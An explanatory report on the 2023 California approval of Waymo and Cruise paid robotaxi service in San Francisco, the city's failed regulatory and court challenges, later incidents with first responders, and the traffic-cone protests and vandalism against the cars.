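# The San Francisco Robotaxi Backlash as a Precedent for Resistance to AI Deployment

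## Who licenses robotaxis in California and what was approved in August 2023

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger carriers in the state. On August 10, 2023, it allowed Waymo, which began as a Google project, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The vote made San Francisco the first major American city with two competing driverless fleets, according to Transport Topics' *San Francisco Approves Waymo, Cruise Operation 24/7*. City officials had asked the CPUC to hold back, and in the weeks before the vote protesters had been immobilizing the cars with traffic cones. The dispute is an early case of a city and some of its residents resisting an AI system that a higher level of government had authorized.

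### Who decides what

California regulates the car and the taxi service separately. State regulations define an autonomous vehicle as one whose hardware and software can drive it "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". The *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed revision of the passenger rules from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), repeats this wording. A company that wants to run autonomous vehicles on public roads must first get a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which has regulated self-driving cars since 2014. To carry passengers, it also needs a permit from the CPUC, whose authority comes from older law on charter-party carriers, the legal class for prearranged passenger transport.

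The DMV approves each car for an operational design domain: the places, hours, speeds and weather in which it may operate. Before issuing a deployment permit, which covers regular service rather than testing, the DMV had to agree that two main conditions were met, according to the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020). The technology had to be designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local rules within its domain, and the manufacturer had to have tested the cars and be satisfied that they were safe. The second condition left much to the manufacturer's judgment. The DMV has since tightened its rules, and makers of ordinary-sized cars must now complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing and submit a structured safety case, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy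 Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

Cities have the least authority. In 2020 the transportation agencies of Los Angeles and San Francisco asked the CPUC for what they called sandbox testing, under which a company could collect fares in a city only with that city's explicit approval. The CPUC refused, agreeing with the companies that a patchwork of local rules would complicate trips between cities and objecting that each city would gain a "veto power" over service within its borders. California cities therefore lack local control, the legal power to license, cap or restrict robotaxis on their own streets, though they may enforce the Vehicle Code and their local ordinances. When the commissioners approved Waymo's application in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), they added that they would not delegate their licensing power to cities by any means.

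Even enforcement was narrow at the time. Cruise itself described it as a power to cite the cars for non-moving violations, in a reply summarized in the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the companion approval. Local officials have since gained some powers. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the DMV's new rules let police cite a company for its cars' moving violations and let local emergency officials close an area to robotaxis. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out. From 2028, a new state law will also allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). None of these measures lets a city decide whether robotaxis may operate, or how many.

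### From free pilots to fares

The CPUC began by authorizing two pilots in May 2018, one with a safety driver in the car and one without, according to its overview of the *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Neither pilot allowed fares. The commissioners wanted passengers to see that the service differed from ordinary transportation and to report on their experience.

By November 2020, seven companies held permits for the CPUC's pilot with a safety driver, and they had reported more than 600,000 autonomous miles. That month, the CPUC set the rules for paid rides both with and without a safety driver, in what is now known as the Deployment Decision, although no company yet held a permit for its driverless pilot.

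The companies had argued that paying customers would produce more realistic data and that fares would help cover their costs. San Francisco's taxi workers replied that fares would encourage companies to deploy at scale before anyone understood the effects. The commissioners sided with the companies and called fares "an appropriate next step".

Two other choices in the Deployment Decision mattered more in 2023 than the fares. San Francisco's transportation agencies, with regional allies, had proposed an expert committee to determine whether each applicant's cars drove more safely than a typical human. The CPUC declined to consider vehicle safety because the DMV already handled it. It also set four broad goals (passenger safety, access for all Californians, better transportation for disadvantaged communities, and lower emissions) but no targets for meeting them. Companies would file quarterly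 reports, and the CPUC would reconsider targets when the industry was more mature. In 2021, the CPUC's *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* amended a detail of the decision and denied the San Francisco agencies' request for a rehearing.

Under the Deployment Decision a company reaches a fare-charging driverless permit in five steps:

1. It obtains a charter-party carrier permit, with the usual duties on insurance, maintenance and records.
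2. It obtains a DMV deployment permit, including an approved operational design domain.
3. It runs at least one car representative of its fleet on California roads for 30 days after the DMV permit arrives.
4. It writes a passenger safety plan, and a plan for telling passengers that the car has no driver and obtaining their consent.
5. It files all of this with the CPUC as an advice letter. The public has 20 days to protest or respond, staff draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote.

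The passenger safety plan mostly covers people inside the car or getting into it. In it, the company explains how it will help riders find the right vehicle, how they can reach a human during the trip and how quickly someone will answer, what happens if a hostile person approaches, and how all of this works for riders who are blind or have limited mobility. If strangers will share rides, the plan must also cover assault and harassment.

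An advice letter is an application under existing rules. The CPUC does not accept protests that would reopen those rules or that rest purely on policy objections, and it rejected most of the city's arguments on these grounds. The CPUC permit also depends on the DMV's continuing approval, so a company suspended by the DMV can no longer use it.

Cruise went through the process first. In June 2022 the CPUC let it charge for driverless rides in a fleet of 30 cars on selected streets, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and only in reasonable weather. The same process is still in use, and on August 14, 2026, the CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's fourth advice letter under the same Deployment Decision. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the DMV had cleared the same areas the year before.

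### What changed on August 10, 2023

In December 2022, Waymo applied for its first driverless deployment permit and Cruise applied to expand the one it had. CPUC staff could have decided Cruise's request themselves because it changed an existing service, but they judged that it raised policy questions for the commissioners. The table shows the situation before and after the vote. Its sources are a CPUC press release (2023) for the companies' earlier permissions, the local news site Mission Local for fleet figures, and a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*.

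| In San Francisco | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Free driverless rides before the vote | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours |
| Paid driverless rides before the vote | None | Part of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Paid driverless rides after the vote | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours |
| Maximum speed after the vote | 65 mph | 35 mph |
| Cars at the time of the vote | 250 | About 300 |
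| CPUC limit on fleet size after the vote | None | None |

The vote allowed both companies to charge for rides without a safety driver aboard. They were already operating in San Francisco day and night, and could already charge for rides with a safety driver. The vote did not expand the area of the city open to driverless cars. Davis Wright Tremaine emphasized this, remarking that the city would have to explain why fares alone should lead to more cars.

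The explanation is probably commercial. A company that gives rides away loses more with every car it adds, and the taxi workers had made much the same point in 2020. Cruise's plans fit this explanation. Mission Local reported that on an earnings call two weeks before the vote, Cruise's chief executive said San Francisco could handle "several thousand" of its cars, which would have meant expanding at least tenfold. Waymo said only that it would grow in a measured way. The CPUC declined to limit the number of cars for either company or to narrow the hours and areas the DMV had approved. It said it expected the companies to be "thoughtful" and to work with emergency responders.

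Before approving Waymo's application, the commissioners had to find that it was complete and that the passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable for the proposed service. Cruise, which already held a permit, needed a revised plan that met the same standard. Staff found that both companies met these requirements.

The CPUC acknowledged that the Deployment Decision contained no criteria for operational performance and did not make approval depend on any threshold of past performance. The commissioners still considered the companies' safety records. They noted that Waymo had reported no injury collisions involving its driverless cars in California to the federal road safety agency, and that Cruise had reported five collisions under its existing permit, none with injuries. The city disputed this account of the companies' safety. The commissioners also called unplanned stops and interference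 at emergency scenes hazardous, and promised to address them in later rulemaking. The CPUC's review did not require anyone to determine how many driverless cars the city's streets could handle.

### The supporters and the vote

Waymo's application drew 38 letters of support and three submissions from critics. About a dozen of the supporters were organizations for disabled people, including the American Council of the Blind, the Blinded Veterans Association and the United Spinal Association. At least as many were business groups, including chambers of commerce, the Golden Gate Restaurant Association and several technology lobbies. Mothers Against Drunk Driving also wrote in favor, as did four state legislators, two services for older people and a charity of the San Francisco firefighters' union. Cruise's application drew 39 letters, with more from neighborhood merchants and private individuals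 than Waymo's had.

Some letters argued that robotaxis would give people who cannot drive more independence. A blind passenger could cross the city without needing a relative, a volunteer or a willing driver. Others wrote about drunk and distracted driving, emissions, or trade. For example, the California Chamber of Commerce (2022) urged approval of Cruise's expansion because the service would connect San Francisco businesses to new customers. Most of the letters came from organizations, so their number is a poor measure of what residents wanted, but they do show that the dispute was not simply between the public and two companies.

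In 2023, supporters had less evidence that robotaxis were safe than their confidence suggested. Later data have been more favorable, at least for Waymo. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, reports a July 2026 finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that Waymo's driverless cars in four cities had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The comparison covers the kinds of crashes that people usually report to the police. It leaves out cases where a car stops in front of a fire engine without touching it, the problem that most troubled the city.

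The CPUC had postponed the vote twice, in June and July. Public comment at the meeting lasted about six and a half hours according to Mission Local, or five and a half according to Transport Topics. People from groups affiliated with the companies packed the auditorium in yellow "Safety for All" shirts, while other speakers complained that the city had become a technology playground. Unions were divided. Locals representing electricians and janitors, which had just signed agreements with Cruise, spoke of new jobs. The Teamsters, the California Labor Federation and many other unions opposed the expansion or asked for more time to study how many workers it would displace.

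The commissioners approved each resolution 3 to 1. Alice Reynolds, Darcie Houck and John Reynolds voted in favor, Genevieve Shiroma voted against, and Karen Douglas was absent. Shiroma had herself proposed the Deployment Decision to the CPUC in 2020 and welcomed it as "an important milestone", as quoted in Roads & Bridges' *California launches two new autonomous vehicle programs*. Three years later, she wanted the companies to explain specifically how they would keep their cars from interfering at emergency scenes, and she asked her colleagues to wait until November 1. The rules she had proposed set no performance standard on that point, so the other three could approve the resolutions without an answer. They asked staff to report back in three months.

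John Reynolds's vote drew the most criticism. He worked at the CPUC from 2013 to 2019, then as a lawyer for Cruise until 2021, and returned to the CPUC as a commissioner in 2022. He stayed out of votes on self-driving cars for his first year, and Bob Stern, a co-author of California's Political Reform Act, told Mission Local that the law required no more than that. Without Reynolds, only two of the five commissioners would have supported the resolutions. Reynolds said that his familiarity with the technology helped him decide, and he accused opponents of relying on anecdotal analysis that lacked rigor. But he conceded in the CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

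## How the city challenged the approval

San Francisco's transportation agencies and the Mayor's Office on Disability protested Waymo's application in January 2023. They wanted driverless service to expand gradually and did not ask for a ban. The SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and transit, praised Waymo as "an industry leader" in consulting the people responsible for the road network. The city asked the CPUC to define measures of readiness for driverless service and to give the public at least 30 days to review the results before each expansion. It also wanted robotaxis kept out of downtown and off the road at peak hours, and fleets to grow only by fixed amounts.

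The city admitted that most of the incidents it had documented involved other companies' cars, which weakened its case against Waymo. It could not tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints because its cars drove better or because they drove less. The companies had claimed confidentiality for much of the operating data they filed with the CPUC, so the city saw only redacted versions. Crash reports could also be hard to get. When someone requested Waymo's crash data from the DMV in 2021, the agency invited the company to seek a court order blocking the release, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023).

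### The first-responder record

The fire department supplied the city's strongest evidence. On August 7, 2023, three days before the vote, at least four commissioners attended a meeting on how driverless cars behaved around emergency crews. The city described the testimony a month later in its application for a rehearing (San Francisco, 2023). Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson had 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with her department's work, up from the 18 the city had cited in May. Some cars had blocked fire stations, so crews had to come from farther away. Others had forced fire engines to back up or go around the block, touched or nearly touched firefighters and hoses, or driven into active emergency scenes. The city's wider log listed almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023, including stalled cars, erratic driving and blocked transit lines.

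Some of the worst examples involved Waymo. In its request to suspend the approval, San Francisco (2023) told the CPUC that on April 25, 2023, a Waymo car did not yield to a fire truck on a narrow street, and the truck had to reverse and find another route. On August 5, a Waymo car stopped between a fire engine and a burning vehicle outside the Legion of Honor museum, and firefighters had to interrupt their work to move it.

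A human driver in the way will usually move when a firefighter shouts or waves. With a driverless car, crews had to phone the company or talk to a remote worker through the car's window, and most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls. Waymo testified that it had sent staff to retrieve a car 58 times, taking ten minutes on average. Nicholson replied that a fire can double in size in one minute, and that some cars had been in the way for half an hour.

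These reports are good evidence that the problem was real, because trained staff wrote them about events they had seen. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happened. Nobody had counted the emergency scenes that the cars passed without trouble, and the number of reports may have risen partly because the fleets grew and firefighters learned to report problems.

### How the CPUC answered

CPUC staff decided that the city's filing did not qualify as a protest and reclassified it as a "response". A valid protest might show, for example, that an application contained a material error. The city had asked for expansion in stages, but the Deployment Decision had set none, so staff treated the request as an attempt to reopen that decision.

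In its *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC's Application* (2023), the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) accepted that the hazards San Francisco described were real but wrote that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the outcome. The Los Angeles transportation department had gone further than San Francisco and asked for local permitting power over the number and location of robotaxis. The CPUC refused, but invited both cities to help design better data reporting.

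The CPUC wanted systematic evidence, which the companies were best placed to collect, but its rules did not require them to track interference with emergency crews. It had begun work on new reporting requirements only in May 2023, and the SFMTA told it that the existing ones "leave large gaps". Commissioner Shiroma, who cast the vote against approval, disagreed that the city's evidence was anecdotal. Commissioner Houck voted in favor but asked staff to return in three months with options for capping the fleets or suspending the programs if interference increased. The city replied that such safeguards should come before unlimited expansion.

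### Two collisions in 1.9 million miles

The two sides also argued over crash rates. In comments dated May 31, 2023, the SFMTA and its partner agencies calculated that Waymo's cars appeared to injure people more often than average human drivers. The calculation was apparently based on two injury collisions in about six months over an estimated 1.9 million miles, or about 105 per 100 million miles. The CPUC objected that the sample was too small to extrapolate from, and that a national average mixes city streets with rural roads and highways.

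A simple model illustrates the first objection. If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, the number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. Two observed collisions are then compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 over the same distance, or roughly 13 to 380 per 100 million miles. American drivers had around 50 injury crashes per 100 million miles in 2022, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the human rate to more than seven times that rate.

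The collisions were also poor evidence about driverless cars, since a test driver sat in the Waymo both times. In June 2022, a driver steered around a merging Waymo and later claimed to have been injured in contact with a pickup truck. Waymo said it had no evidence that any of the vehicles had touched. In July, another driver rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red arrow and left the scene.

The city could use the same reasoning against the CPUC's conclusion that Waymo had "a good safety record". Waymo had passed its first million miles without a human driver only around the start of 2023. Under the Poisson model, even a million miles with no injury collisions would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 300 per 100 million miles. The city cited Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies self-driving safety. He had testified that the companies had each driven between one and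 three million miles and would need about 100 million before they could claim to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Even a precise crash rate would leave out the cars that blocked a fire engine without hitting it.

Neither side had enough data to settle the question. The uncertainty favored the companies because the Deployment Decision did not require them to show that their cars were safer than human drivers, and the city had no other standard to hold them to.

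### From the motion to stay to the Court of Appeal

On August 16, six days after the vote, the city asked the CPUC to suspend both approvals while it prepared its request for a rehearing. The CPUC considers four things when deciding whether to grant such a stay: whether the party asking would otherwise suffer serious or irreparable harm, whether it is likely to win, which side a wrong decision would hurt more, and anything else relevant to the case. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on another.

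San Francisco argued that a stay would do Waymo little harm, because the company could continue testing and keep every driverless car it already had on the road. This was also a problem for the city, since the incidents it complained of had happened under the earlier permissions, which a stay would not have changed. The city replied that charging fares would lead to much larger fleets, in busier places and at busier times. Waymo's permit remained in force during the dispute.

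In its rehearing application of September 11, 2023, the city made three legal arguments:

1. The CPUC had used the wrong procedure. Its own rules reserve advice letters for requests that it expects to be uncontroversial and free of important policy questions, and they allow no evidentiary hearing. The city cited earlier cases in which the CPUC had moved disputes of this kind into formal proceedings.
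2. The CPUC had neglected its duty to protect the public. The law on charter-party carriers directs it to promote "carrier and public safety", and the city argued that it could not leave this to the DMV.
3. The CPUC had skipped the environmental review that state law requires for decisions with foreseeable environmental effects. The CPUC had said that it needed data from the new service to judge those effects.

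The CPUC modified its resolution in November 2023 but left Waymo's permit in place, and the city took the case to the California Court of Appeal. By then Cruise had lost its permits, and the case concerned only Waymo. At a hearing in November 2024, the city's lawyers told the judges that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*).

The court ruled for the CPUC on January 14, 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. The California constitution created the CPUC, and courts give its findings a "strong presumption" of correctness, according to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary of the case by the law firm Perkins Coie. Judges may overturn a finding only if no reasonable person could have reached it. The city therefore could not win just by showing that gradual expansion would have been wiser,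 or that Shiroma had read the evidence better than her colleagues.

Each of the city's arguments failed under that standard. The judges found it reasonable for the CPUC to concentrate on passengers and leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. They said the CPUC may choose its own procedures, and that the Deployment Decision had authorized the advice letter. They also accepted that Waymo's record was good, because its incidents were few and mostly minor. A few traffic violations did not change their view, because the CPUC denies or revokes a carrier's permit only for "repeated or egregious" ones. The judges also rejected the city's crash rate as an "extrapolated number", according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025).

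The court added that nobody had challenged the Deployment Decision, so the CPUC did not have to reconsider its policies when it applied them to Waymo. The city's agencies had, however, asked the CPUC to rehear that decision, in SFMTA's *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, and the CPUC had refused in 2021. They did not then go to court, which California law gave them 30 days to do. In mid-2021, the city thus lost its best chance to contest the rules. Cruise and Waymo started driverless operations in San Francisco in 2022, so almost all the evidence in the city's later filings comes from after the deadline.

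The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has also rejected objections from other local governments. In 2024, officials in Los Angeles and San Mateo County tried to stop Waymo from expanding into their areas, but the CPUC overruled them, TechSpot reported. The CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024) rejected Los Angeles's last request that October. In 2026, San Diego's transit agency protested that local governments should have a say in whether robotaxis come to their communities. CPUC staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that this would "relitigate" the Deployment Decision and that local control was a matter for the CPUC's current rulemaking.

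### Bills on local control

The legislature could give cities the power that the CPUC has refused them. State Senator Dave Cortese tried to do this with SB 915, which would have let cities create their own robotaxi permits and limit the vehicles' numbers and hours. The bill passed the Senate, but Cortese shelved it in mid-2024, before the Assembly voted on it.

A more modest bill, AB 1777, became law that September. It gave police the power, starting in July 2026, to cite companies for their cars' moving violations. An officer issues a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must forward it to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, so its effect depends on how the DMV responds.

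Cities are still asking for more authority over driverless cars. In September 2026, the San Diego City Council voted unanimously to urge state leaders to let cities decide whether and how the cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution has no legal effect on Waymo.

### The blackout, the July 4 gridlock and the freeway ban

On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections around the city. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars sent so many requests at once that the replies came late. The city's complaints in 2023 had mostly been about individual cars in the wrong place, but this time a single cause stopped many cars at once,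 when emergency services were already busy.

In January, SFMTA filed *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) in the CPUC's new rulemaking on robotaxis. The agency said it was still analyzing the blackout and had no final conclusions. But it warned that future cars without a steering wheel or pedals would need a tow truck if they stalled, whereas police and firefighters had often cleared stalled robotaxis by driving them away. It also asked regulators to consider what an operator should have ready if its whole fleet fails, for example after an earthquake.

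On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars were caught up in the holiday gridlock. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes this as the most notorious of a series of incidents in which the cars stalled, ran out of battery or needed towing. On July 28, Mayor Daniel Lurie stood with Congressman Kevin Mullin at a city fire station as Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency responders, entering crime scenes and backing up intersections. Lurie did not oppose the company and had welcomed it onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars, the year before. According to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), the blackout and the July 4 jams had brought the cars under public scrutiny even in a technology town.

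The CPUC has responded within its existing process. In May 2026, while reviewing Waymo's latest expansion, staff asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and how it communicates with passengers. Staff approved the expansion on August 14, less than six weeks after the gridlock. The only protests came from San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee, which had cited the San Francisco blackout. The CPUC has also proposed revising its passenger rules, but it has not offered cities a veto.

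The DMV has acted more forcefully. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and in San Francisco another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Before Waymo can return, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, two of the problems the city had described to the CPUC in 2023. The company also stopped freeway driving in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A week after the ban took effect, San Diego transportation officials renewed their call for local control, citing the ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026,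 *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

### Places where opponents acted earlier

Opponents in New York began from a stronger position because state law has long required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, with an exception for supervised testing. Waymo received permission in August 2025 to test up to eight cars in New York City with a specialist behind the wheel, but it could not offer driverless rides unless the legislature changed the law. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial service outside the city. She withdrew the proposal the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

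The New York opponents only had to keep a bill from passing, without proving that the cars were dangerous or that an agency had acted unreasonably. The state still made the decision, so their success was more a victory for early opposition than for local control. Boston city councilors also acted before any driverless service had begun. In 2025, with Teamsters support, they proposed an ordinance that would require a study first and a human safety operator in every commercial self-driving car.

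## Traffic cones, vandalism and fires

While the city's agencies argued before the CPUC, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis with traffic cones and explained its reasons to reporters. Other people later smashed, slashed or burned the cars, usually without giving a reason. The evidence of motive differs greatly from case to case, though news reports often list these acts together as one backlash.

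### Why a driverless car is easy to stop

Developers program self-driving cars to be very cautious. In KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who studied open-source driving software, said developers accept some needless stops because a safety violation would be so serious. An ordinary object can therefore stop a car even when the way ahead is safe.

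An empty robotaxi with a traffic cone on its hood flashes its hazard lights and waits, because there is no driver to take the cone off. Reports differ on why a cone stops the car. Mission Local (2023) wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, while Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* (2023) said that a cone on the hood blocks the sensors. Waymo said the protesters misunderstood how its cars operate, but according to KQED, neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about why cones disable them.

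Crowds can exploit the same caution. A driver surrounded by hostile people can sound the horn, edge forward or back away, but a robotaxi will not push through them. An article from The Verge, carried by TechYes (2025), called the cars "sitting ducks" during unrest. Designers cannot simply remove this weakness, because a car that would drive at people would be far more dangerous than a stalled one.

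### The coning campaign

Safe Street Rebel campaigns for cycling, walking and public transit, and against what it calls car dominance. It first drew attention in 2021, in a dispute over reopening the Great Highway to cars. A year later, its members were blocking vehicles parked in the bike lanes on Valencia Street. One member told the technology newsletter Disconnect that they got the idea for coning at Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride, where they saw a cone disable a driverless car.

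The group held its "Week of Cone" in early July 2023 to draw attention to the CPUC vote, then scheduled for July 13. On July 8, a Mission Local reporter followed four members as they cycled around with cones in their baskets. They stopped three cars before going home at 11 p.m. On their best night that week they stopped about ten cars, one of them a Cruise car that they stopped more than once. One of their posts drew 4.6 million views, and about 35 news outlets asked for interviews.

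The activist who spoke to Disconnect complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles and that San Francisco was already heavily surveilled. But the main objection was that "all cars are bad", whoever or whatever drives them. The group wanted fewer cars, more protected bike lanes and free transit. It expected Waymo and Cruise to do what Uber and Lyft had done, which in the group's view was to promise less traffic and lower emissions but increase both.

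Safe Street Rebel also objected to how the decision was made. The CPUC's commissioners were unelected, and one activist said San Francisco "did not consent to this". The city had a similar complaint about its lack of local control. Many of the group's members worked in the technology industry, and they were not hostile to technology as such. One member told Mission Local that people should be able to "choose what technology we want in our society".

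The group tried to cone only empty cars. Dark windows sometimes hid passengers, and after one swore at them from inside a Waymo, members agreed to call "clear" once they were sure a car was empty. They also avoided bus stops and the middle of intersections, and said they did not take cones that marked real hazards. Even so, a coned car could block a street until someone came to move it, and stalled cars were one of the city's main complaints. The SFMTA said it did not endorse any action that might cause more of them. Waymo called coning vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. The members stayed anonymous because they did not know whether coning was legal.

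Coning continued after the August vote. Later that month, KQED reported that the group was responsible for dozens of incidents over the previous few months and that its members were still going out at night.

### Whether coning delayed the vote

When the CPUC postponed its vote a second time, Safe Street Rebel called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working", according to Disconnect.

The CPUC first postponed the vote in late June, before the Week of Cone, so the protest cannot have caused that delay. According to Tech Brew (2023), the CPUC cited "further review" one day before the scheduled vote. In the preceding days, organizations representing firefighters, police officers and deputy sheriffs had written to oppose the expansion. CBS News' *Vote postponed on robotaxi expansion amid first responder backlash* also connected the delay to emergency workers' complaints.

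The second postponement came during the Week of Cone, so the timing at least fits the group's claim. *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco* (Curry, 2023) reported that a commissioner had requested the delay and that the CPUC would not say why. Pete Bigelow, an automotive journalist, told Curry that the companies had probably supplied too little data. SFist (2023) attributed the delay to complaints from police and firefighters, and Axios mentioned both the officials' complaints and the cones. 48 Hills' *CPUC delays decision on robotaxis in SF; drivers ask for loan repayment* (2023) said the reasons were "not clear to anyone".

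The best clue is how the CPUC used the extra month. On July 26, Commissioner Shiroma summoned the companies and the city's emergency services to the August 7 meeting on first responders. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner’s Ruling Setting Status Conference/All Party Meeting to Address Safety Issues* (2023), she cited as reasons the unions' letters, the fire chief's television interviews and a Cruise car that had allegedly stopped on a road responders may have needed after a mass shooting. She asked how often the cars stopped unexpectedly and how long it took to move them, but did not mention the cones.

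Officials may not have wanted to credit a possibly illegal protest, so her silence does not prove that coning had no influence. But the complaints from emergency workers can explain both delays, while the Week of Cone could explain only one. Three days after the meeting, the commissioners still approved both companies' requests. The campaign won publicity, but there is little evidence that it changed the CPUC's timetable and none that it changed the decision.

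### Vandalism in San Francisco

The most famous attack took place in Chinatown on February 10, 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations. A witness told The Autopian (2024) that a Waymo was at the front of a small traffic jam when someone jumped on its hood and broke the windshield. After about 30 seconds, a second person climbed on. Others began to clap, smash windows with skateboards and spray graffiti. Someone set off a firework under the car, and then another inside set it on fire. Many bystanders were shocked and only filmed.

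The car was empty and nobody was hurt. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024), police identified a 14-year-old boy as the suspect, and prosecutors filed charges. The police gave no motive. In ABC7's *Waymo car set on fire, vandalized in San Francisco's Chinatown, video shows* (2024), one witness said the crowd was venting rage "for really no reason at all", and another said most of those responsible were young teenagers.

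Journalists nevertheless connected the fire to the robotaxi dispute. Mollman (2024), in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, could not tell whether a celebration had gotten out of hand or the crowd disliked robotaxis, but also described the coning campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco’s Chinatown* (2024) also called the motive unclear, then described a campaign for more local control that unions and Los Angeles officials had begun before the fire.

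In June 2024, Waymo reported that someone had slashed the tires of 20 of its robotaxis in three days, some with passengers aboard. The suspect, a 36-year-old, was driving an overdue rental car. When a tow truck came for it, the suspect allegedly slashed the tires of both vehicles, broke their windows and then vandalized five occupied vehicles nearby, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024). The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) brought 17 counts of vandalism over the robotaxis, in addition to an earlier case. The suspect pleaded not guilty, and a public defender told KQED that the client was "in need of help and not jail". The number of robotaxis suggests that the suspect sought them out, but the damage to other vehicles makes it less likely that the motive was opposition to driverless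 cars.

Waymo also sued the suspect, seeking about $22,000 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages. In a separate suit, it accused a Tesla driver from Oakland of ramming one of its cars twice and threatening an employee who came to the scene. It sought about $183,000 from the driver and the removal of a post that blamed the Waymo for the crash. Dodds noted in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* that, by Waymo's own count, only 352 people had viewed the post. The company called the post defamatory and argued that, as a new kind of service, it was especially sensitive to criticism of its safety.

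In August 2025, prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man over four attacks on Waymo cars in the SoMa district. In the first, he allegedly dove onto the hood and put a cone on the car's sensors. In the last, he "yelled incoherently" and caved in the windshield with a passenger inside, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). He was already on release in other cases, one involving damage to a Waymo. Prosecutors described no political aim, so the cone alone does not connect him to Safe Street Rebel.

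Around the same time, a crowd in the Marina District caused less harm, in what looks more like late-night entertainment than a protest. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, described men climbing onto a Waymo at about 2 a.m. while onlookers cheered. At one point, three Waymos were stalled. Waymo said the car was empty and had no visible damage. The police cleared the crowd, with no confirmed arrests.

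In a much more frightening attack in the same district in May 2026, two people began to smash a Waymo while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes he could not honk the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger. Waymo later refused to give him the car's video. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. In the tire-slashing cases, by contrast, prosecutors said the cars' cameras had recorded every incident.

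### The Los Angeles fires of June 2025

On June 8, 2025, protesters against federal immigration raids gathered in downtown Los Angeles and spilled onto the 101 Freeway at about 3:30 p.m. Around 5 p.m., a group came upon five Waymo cars lined up on Los Angeles Street. They slashed the tires, smashed the windows, painted slogans against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and set three of the cars on fire, according to a Los Angeles Times account carried by OODA Loop.

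FOX LA's *Waymo cars set on fire as Los Angeles immigration raids protests continue* (2025) reported a higher count, at least five burned vehicles near Union Station. The counts may differ because more cars caught fire after the first three, but 404 Media (2025) could not confirm a number.

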